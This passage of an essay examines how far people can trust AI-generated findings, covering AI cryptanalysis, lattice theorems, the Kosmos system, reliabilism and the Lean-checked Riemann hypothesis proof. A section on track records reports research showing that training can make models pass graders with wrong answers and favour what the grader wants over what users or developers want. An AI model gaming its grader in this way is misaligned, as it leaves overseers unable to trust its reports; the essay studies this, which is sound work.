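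Withdrawing HAWK also required a judgement that no program could make. As Green points out, doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to want it.

### An attack that nobody can run

The improved attack on AES came out the same day and was much harder to check. AES encrypts a message by scrambling it in repeated rounds, ten in the version Claude studied. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the cipher's safety margin. Claude's attack works against seven rounds and, by Anthropic's analysis, is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

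Nobody can run the attack to time it, however, because the attacker would first need encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At a trillion encryptions a second, this would take more than a trillion years. Green therefore thinks it is unclear how real the speed-up is, since an analysis on paper may overlook details that matter. Claude found the attack in about a week. Two researchers at Anthropic, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

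Claude later found an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers don't yet know exactly how many messages it needs or why some keys are harder to recover than others. But because they can pick a random key and watch the program recover it, they are much more confident that this attack is correct than they are about the AES attack, even after a month of studying that one.

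A formal proof could have settled some of the doubts about AES, but Green warns that experts would still have to check that it proves the right statement. If the proof is of an attack, they also have to work out what the statement means for the systems people use.

### What the lattice theorems meant

This second task was the difficult one when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time.

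An algorithm's running time is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial time is in between, and usually much closer to polynomial. The difference matters because cryptographers choose lattice problems in the hope that every attack takes exponential time. But a theorem about growth may be little help in estimating how many steps it takes to break a particular key. For example, suppose an algorithm takes n raised to the power of c log₂ n steps, for some constant c. If n is 1,024, this is 2¹⁰⁰ steps when c is 1, and 2²⁰⁰ when c is 2. Both running times are quasi-polynomial. An attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps is hopeless, but one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ would worry people who want their secrets to stay safe for decades.

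Somebody also had to compare the problems in the theorem with the ones that protect real systems. The United States has adopted two lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new algorithm breaks neither. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised people to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

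Other cryptographers can check the panel's first conclusion by comparing the theorem's conditions with the published standards. They can't yet check whether the attack will improve, so for now that judgment depends on the panel's experience. The advice to keep moving depends on that experience and on how likely people think it is that quantum computers will break the older systems first. A non-specialist who hears that Lean has verified the results should therefore be certain of the theorems but somewhat less certain of the panel's reassurance.

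### Chilled mice

Empirical findings have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends hours reading papers and writing code to analyse the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system analysed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had been cooled, and concluded that cooling mainly changed the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Scientists had already drawn the same conclusion from the same data in a then-unpublished manuscript that Kosmos had not seen.

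This is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data properly. It is weaker evidence about how cooling affects mice, because both analyses used the same measurements. If somebody had mishandled the samples, the people and the AI system would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. To find out whether cooling has this effect on mice in general, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with more mice.

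In a broader test of Kosmos from the same work, independent scientists assessed 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 per cent for statements about the existing literature, and only 57.9 per cent for statements that combined evidence to interpret it. With so few statements these figures are rough, but they suggest that readers should trust Kosmos's numbers much more than its explanations of them. The explanations are also harder to check, because readers can't rerun an interpretation as they can a data analysis.

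People are also running short of time to check AI findings. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of AI agents a field of research and telling them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated they would need months for a full review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. If people can't check each finding, they may have to decide whether to trust the process that produced it.

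### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe its results. Often the person can easily learn what they're missing, as a biologist can learn how a microscope works. A process is essentially opaque if the limits of the human mind prevent the person from ever learning all of this. Humphreys thought many computer simulations were already essentially opaque, because they take too many steps for anyone to follow.

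Trained neural networks are opaque for a further reason. A simulation's programmers know what rules it follows, but Duede and Davey note that in general nobody can say what rules a trained network uses to get from a question to an answer, even though anyone with access to the network can look up all the numbers inside it and its developers understand the procedure that trained it.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process. They start from Alvin Goldman's reliabilism. Goldman compared a process that tends to produce true beliefs to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. On Goldman's view, you don't need to know how the machine works, or even have evidence that it is reliable, as long as it is.

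Durán and Formanek think scientists should have such evidence. In their version, computational reliabilism, a scientist can believe a simulation's results without following its steps, but must be able to give reasons for thinking the simulation reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations;
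- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts, which is fairly weak evidence by itself.

They illustrate the second with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other assumed that people within each area mix evenly. The simulations predicted similar timing for the peak, but the one that assumed even mixing predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected. The modellers could explain this gap by that assumption. Someone using the results therefore had good reason to trust the timing and knew why to be more careful about the size.

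Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general. It applies well to AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Nobody can follow how it arrives at a shape, but people can compare its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. The philosopher Zakharova argues that what AlphaFold has learned can even count as scientific knowledge, provided science as a whole uses it properly.

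Humphreys saw a difficulty for any account based on reliability. Suppose a facial-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect, but one day flags someone who is obviously innocent. One more mistake hardly changes its error rate, yet people might reasonably stop relying on it. How reliable a system must be also depends on what people will do with its answers. An AI system that is wrong about half of the drugs it recommends could be very useful to a laboratory that tests them all. But one that was wrong about even one cipher in a hundred could do great harm if people used the ciphers it approved without checking them.

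### Whether somebody has to answer for the finding

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects that reliability is not enough, because science is also held together by trust between scientists. Scientists depend on work they can't check. Like Hardwig, she thinks this is acceptable because the colleagues who did the work are answerable for it and can be trusted, in the sense in which trust can be betrayed. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its designers, who do understand it. But nobody fully understands a trained neural network, including its developers. Koskinen concludes that no one can take full responsibility for the network's results, and that scientists who use them are relying on it blindly.

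Koskinen gives the example of a sticker that looks to people like a small psychedelic jumble of colours. When researchers put it in a scene, image-recognition systems reported a toaster, whatever else was there. The developers of those systems may have been honest and careful, but they couldn't have warned anyone about a weakness they didn't know of. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but she complains that they don't say who is responsible.

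In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that you can take responsibility for something without fully understanding it. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, though they often have no idea why the child did it. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if full understanding were necessary, they couldn't answer for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control their systems so that they work reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's view would let AI companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody was able to take responsibility. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that demanding full transparency from AI before trusting its outputs may be unusually strict.

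The comparison with parents shows that someone can be liable for what they don't fully understand, but liability is only a weak reason to believe a finding. Parents who pay for a window their three-year-old broke can't promise that it won't happen again. Liability gives a company a motive to reduce its model's mistakes, but a scientist still needs to know how often the model is wrong.

*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) has a better answer for someone deciding what to believe. Scientists need good tests of AlphaFold2's reliability on the kind of problem they are working on, and they need to trust the people who ran those tests, but not anyone who understands its inner workings. Someone is still accountable, as Koskinen proposes, but for testing the system, which a person can do. Testing would not have exposed the sticker problem until somebody thought to test for it, but scientists also discover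 some of a trusted colleague's weaknesses only when something goes wrong.

Koskinen's objection matters most for results that people accept mainly because an AI system produced them. She accepts that scientists may use an opaque system to come up with ideas if they justify those ideas separately. She points out that a colleague's thinking is opaque too, but the argument the colleague publishes is open to everyone, and others can judge it without knowing how it came about. The same is true of the cap set and the attack on HAWK-256, because the evidence for them doesn't depend on how Claude or any other model found them.

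### A genius with a good record

Duede and Davey make a similar distinction within mathematics. They agree with Burge that Appel and Haken could know the results of their four-colour program a priori. They call the program mathematically transparent, meaning that Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case it was checking and how, and could in principle have done the work themselves. A language model is not transparent in this way, so they deny that anyone can gain a priori knowledge of a theorem by relying on its output alone.

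Duede and Davey compare the model to Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. If the genius has been right often enough, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next announcement, but Duede and Davey don't think this amounts to mathematical knowledge. If the model writes a formal proof and a transparent proof checker accepts it, however, people can know the theorem a priori, even if nobody could ever read the proof. Their knowledge then comes from the checker and not from the model.

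Duede and Davey can accept that a genius who had been right ten thousand times would be a safer guide than most journals, because their claim is about the kind of reason people have, not its strength. But one practical reason to prefer a proof checker is that it tests the proof in question. The genius's record covers other theorems, and the next one may be harder or of a different type.

They end by asking whether people could attach transparent checks to AI systems outside mathematics as well. In some cases they already can. The test for a valid HAWK signature is a short, well-understood program that checks the attack much as a proof checker checks a theorem. No such program can check Kosmos's interpretations or the lattice panel's forecast, so people have to judge those by how often their source has been right.

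### What an AI system's record is worth

Suppose an AI system has answered 300 questions and people have confirmed that every answer was right. If its error rate were 1 per cent or more, it would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance of getting them all right. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that its error rate is below 1 per cent, assuming that its mistakes are independent and that the next question resembles the first 300.

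Mistakes by copies of one model are often not independent, which is also why ten similar checkers were little better than three in the earlier calculation. Suppose the 300 questions fall into ten groups, and the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on whether it has learned the method that group requires. A perfect score is then no stronger evidence than ten correct answers, and a model that failed on a quarter of such groups would still have nearly a 6 per cent chance of achieving it. Human colleagues who trained together share some mistakes too, but a research field contains many people with different habits, while thousands of findings may now come from one model. This happened on a small scale when the sign error made OpenAI withdraw three papers at once.

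The second assumption is also doubtful, because the questions in a record are usually ones whose answers people could check. A model may do well on those and badly on the rest, and companies' training methods could widen this gap. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. If the grader passes a wrong answer that looks right, training rewards that answer as much as a correct one.

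The following invented figures illustrate how this can affect a record. They give the results of 1,000 answers before and after training.

| | Right | Wrong, and the grader notices | Wrong, but the grader passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| After training | 956 | 4 | 40 |

The model has improved, from 100 mistakes to 44. Anyone who sees only the grader's verdicts would think it had improved much more, because the grader now fails 4 answers instead of 80. But the answers that the grader passes have become less reliable. About 4.0 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent before training.

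Some evidence suggests that training can push models in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. This shows that training can change whose wishes a model follows, so one version's track record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave, even if the next is more capable. The run included no safety training, and the researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often released models behave like this.

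Human researchers also learn what referees will accept, and some write to satisfy them. But a researcher might submit a few papers a year, and usually has to answer to colleagues who later try to use them. A model in training may produce an enormous number of answers, each with no consequence except the grader's score, so it has far more opportunity to learn what the grader overlooks.

A track record is still useful if it was collected in a way that training can't have distorted. The best tests use questions whose answers hadn't yet been published, so nobody could have given them to the grader. AlphaFold2 earned much of its reputation in a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not released. The chilled mice were also a test of this kind, though only a single one. For a judgement that nobody can check for years, such as whether an attack on a cipher will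 improve, people can look at how the same version of the system did on similar forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Without such a record, the system's successes with theorems and working attacks are only weak evidence that its forecast is right.

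## Acceptance without understanding

Several kernels have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so number theorists can believe it without relying on an AI system's record. But two weeks after Alpöge released the proof, nobody had written out the whole argument in a form people could read, and mathematicians had accepted the theorem without knowing why it is true.

Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, the mathematical community became able to state publicly its grounds for accepting the theorem. On their account, understanding the proof also requires grasping how its ideas depend on each other, well enough to question them. People might ask which steps are new, whether the argument would work for functions other than the ones it covers, or what goes wrong if you drop an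 assumption. They can't answer these questions just by knowing that a kernel accepted the proof.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for caring whether mathematicians understand the results they accept. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed in 1993 that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding, and that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come mainly from formal checking. He thought that most people who were unhappy with the four-colour proof didn't doubt the theorem but wanted a proof they could understand.

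Thurston had seen his own field decline when understanding failed to spread. As a young man he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he would soon answer all its good questions. Thurston believed that plenty remained. But his papers were forbidding to readers who didn't share his background, and newcomers learned little from them about how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others took them up.

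This is one man's recollection, and people may have left foliations for other reasons. The theorems were correct and nobody was wrong to accept them, but the field suffered because mathematicians received them without the thinking behind them.

### Rav's oracle

The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related argument in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could determine whether any properly stated mathematical claim is true, setting aside logicians' proof that no such machine can exist. Weatherall and Wolfson explain that Rav thought the machine would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Enayat adds that, for Rav, a proof contains constructions, strategies and links to other problems that are missing from the theorem itself.

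A small example shows what he meant. Suppose you ask the machine whether the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and it answers yes. You could prove this by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Someone who has seen this proof can add up any evenly spaced list. The machine could confirm the general formula too, but you would have to think of the formula first, and the pairing is what suggests it.

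Rav's own example was Goldbach's conjecture. Attempts to prove it produced methods that mathematicians now use on many other questions about primes, and these methods would still be valuable if the conjecture turned out to be false.

Rav makes a good case that answers aren't enough, but he doesn't show that having them does any harm. A mathematician with such a machine could ask it about each lemma in a planned proof and avoid spending years on a false one. Unlike the machine's answers, the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof contains the whole argument, including any new methods, though these are hard to extract. Rav thought that formalizing a proof separates its symbols from their meaning, and Alpöge's archive, which has no explanatory comments, comes close to what he feared.

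Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That may be true for a theorem nobody was waiting for, but it is harder to believe about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which thousands of published results already assume.

### Tao on proofs that smell right

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao warned in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians would increasingly meet proofs produced without the reasoning people need to discover and understand them. They said that experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before checking the details. An argument smells good partly because it has a story, so the reader can tell which part overcomes the main difficulty, which parts are new and which are routine.

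Such a story also gives people a reason to believe the result. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the author has isolated each difficulty and used a clear strategy to deal with it, the mistake is probably repairable. Haken had this sort of confidence in the four-colour proof. AI-written text makes the smell test less reliable, since it can look flawless and still contain a basic error, such as Klowden and Tao's example of the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

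A formal proof doesn't need to seem plausible to be trusted, because the kernel has checked every step. Understanding the proof therefore adds little to the case for its theorem, but much more to the case for the next theorem, which the kernel hasn't checked. If somebody changes an assumption and the code no longer compiles, Lean will report which line failed, but a person who understands the proof may see whether its strategy can still work.

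Tao returned to the subject in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. According to Enayat, he discussed what happens when people produce and verify proofs faster than anyone can absorb them.

### Friedman's personal scepticism

In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a Lean-verified claim is "basically an appeal to authority." He was writing in November 2026, a week before the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared, about the papers OpenAI had released in October. He says he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

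Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who would accept nothing he could still doubt. Friedman admits that nobody can live like that, but he thinks mathematicians can come unusually close because their objects are abstract. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis: a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Trying and failing to picture a line that meets the circle in three will convince you of this. You can then also see at once that an ellipse behaves the same way and a kidney-shaped curve does not, which you wouldn't learn from a certificate.

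Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. He sees Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic. But a human sceptic asks questions that somebody has to answer. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its papers, so readers didn't know whom to ask.

If believing the Riemann hypothesis is an appeal to authority, the authority is a public procedure that anyone who doubts the result may repeat. In practice, few people can, because they need a large computer and some idea of how to use Lean. To judge the statement, they also have to know what the zeta function is and how Mathlib defines it. Most believers have neither repeated the procedure nor judged the statement, so Friedman is right that they are trusting someone.

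But, as with Buzzard's report on Fermat's Last Theorem, believers are only trusting someone's account of what a program did. A false account would be easy to expose, though this protects them only if enough people are able and willing to check. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann hypothesis proof within a day, while there may be nobody who does the same for a minor theorem among OpenAI's October results.

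Rerunning the check wouldn't satisfy Friedman, because he would learn only that the proof had passed and nothing about primes. His complaint is more about understanding than about authority. Mathematicians can rightly accept a theorem even if none of them knows it by his standard, as they do with the classification of finite simple groups.

Friedman's account of his training suggests how to keep his method and still accept results. His teachers routinely challenged his claims, though he suspects that they seldom disbelieved him. A number theorist can likewise cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem and still question its proof. Personal scepticism is most useful for asking whether a formal statement means what people think it does, which the kernel can't check.

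### Making the Riemann hypothesis proof readable

Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. A draft was ready on 21 November, the day of the certificate, and by the next day it had grown from 164 pages to 265. The guide covers only the zeta function, not related functions. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which bounds a certain weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

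These hypotheses show where the explanation is incomplete. They are no reason to doubt the theorem, which Lean has checked. The guide works through the simplest case in full and lists both the published results that the Lean proof uses and what remains to be written up.

Sernau's rewrite of 25 November reduces the length instead. The compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. At 40 lines to a page, it would fill about 2,800 pages. A person reading five pages a day would finish in about a year and a half, though Lean code is much harder to read than prose. A "readable" edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines. According to the release, no mathematician had read the compact edition through. Bartosz Naskręcki had AI agents read it unit by unit and published their reading as a guide, with a warning that no human had refereed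 it.

On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, in which mathematicians work together on a problem in public online. One of its stated goals is a human-readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization. The project could assign each of Rubinstein's hypotheses to people who know the relevant area. This may be the only practical way to proceed, because few people know all the mathematics involved. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

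Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute predicted in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. By early December mathematicians had a much shorter formal proof, an outline with thirteen gaps and a plan for working together, but no complete proof that a person could read. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distil the ideas, and they could both be right.

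### What people can build in the meantime

Some benefits of the theorem don't depend on understanding its proof. Rabin's test for primes, for example, picks numbers at random and could miss every witness that n is composite. Gary Miller had shown in the 1970s how to remove the element of chance if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, and Eric Bach later proved that every composite n then has a witness no larger than

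2(ln n)²

For a number of 100 digits, this limit is at most about 106,000. You can try every number up to the limit, and if none is a witness, n is prime. Before November 2026, this showed that n was prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. Now it is a proof, and a reader doesn't have to trust anyone to have chosen the numbers at random. A fast method that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002, but it is slower than this one. To use the test, you need to know that the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, but not why it holds.

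Acceptance also helps the people trying to explain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that they can start from a checked theorem and ask why a particular device works. Few people would spend a year explaining a proof that might be wrong, a risk that those who studied Mochizuki's papers had to take. And when the explainers find a simplification, they can formalize it and have Lean check that the proof still works.

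### What people lose by not understanding

The same essay calls the gap between a settled truth and its explanation an "understanding debt", and holds that methods spread only through people who understand them. Huiberts similarly warns that badly explained ideas don't enter the canon. This was surely true of Thurston's foliations, but it may no longer be quite true. Sernau's group and Claude reworked the whole Riemann hypothesis proof although no mathematician had read the result through, so an AI system can do something useful with an argument that people can't yet follow. It might also apply the method to other functions. People could then keep getting new theorems without understanding the ideas behind them. For Thurston that would defeat the purpose of mathematics, though it would hardly matter to an engineer who only wants to use the theorems.

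People can also mistake what a theorem covers. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis, that infinitely many primes are like 7 in that their reciprocals have the longest repeating block possible for a prime of their size (1/7 is 0.142857142857…). But Hooley needed the hypothesis for a wider family of functions than the November release covers. Somebody who hears that "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" has been proved might delete the condition from Hooley's theorem. No kernel would catch the error, because nobody would have formalized that step. Reading the formal statement carefully is enough to avoid the mistake, but people who have worked through a proof are less likely to make it because they know which functions the proof deals with.

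The most serious harm may be slow to appear. The people who noticed the problem with the zeta function's value at 1 in Mathlib's early statement of the hypothesis knew the subject well, as did those who worked out that value. Mathematicians mostly get this knowledge by studying proofs and defending their own, as Friedman did. If students no longer have a reason to do this, fewer people will be able to write formal statements or notice when one is wrong, and acceptance depends on people with those skills. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, and formalization could also attract new people to the work.

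### Whether to wait

None of these drawbacks is a good reason to keep treating the Riemann hypothesis as unproved. Number theorists would have to keep writing "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" even though they know it does, and the extra words wouldn't explain anything.

Waiting for an explanation used to make more sense. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians accepted it only after several teams had written long accounts that filled in his arguments. Explaining the proof was the only way to check it, so the people who explained it also earned credit for establishing the theorem. Lean can now check a proof without anyone explaining it, so everyone will already believe Alpöge's result by the time someone explains the proof.

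That makes it important to find other rewards for explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians get academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they traditionally have for proving an open problem. Huiberts puts the duty to explain a theorem on whoever proves it, and says they should at least identify which steps needed new ideas. Journals can enforce this by rejecting papers, but a company that posts manuscripts on its own site can ignore the journals. Meanwhile, volunteers are doing some of the work of explaining OpenAI's results, and Nellore and colleagues have opened their project to students and enthusiasts as well as professors.

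Tao has suggested a stricter rule of thumb, that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has passed formal verification. The rule is sensible for journals because it gives authors a reason to learn what they have proved. Alpöge partly followed it by releasing the code without a paper. But using the rule to decide which theorems to build on would mean ignoring good evidence.

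The Clay Mathematics Institute can wait because it is deciding whether to award a million dollars, not whether to cite a theorem. Its rules require publication, a two-year delay and general acceptance, and its December statement defends the slow pace. The institute says that broad acceptance "flows from understanding". Number theorists who now use the Riemann hypothesis have accepted it in a weaker sense, but they can do so without claiming that anyone should receive the prize.
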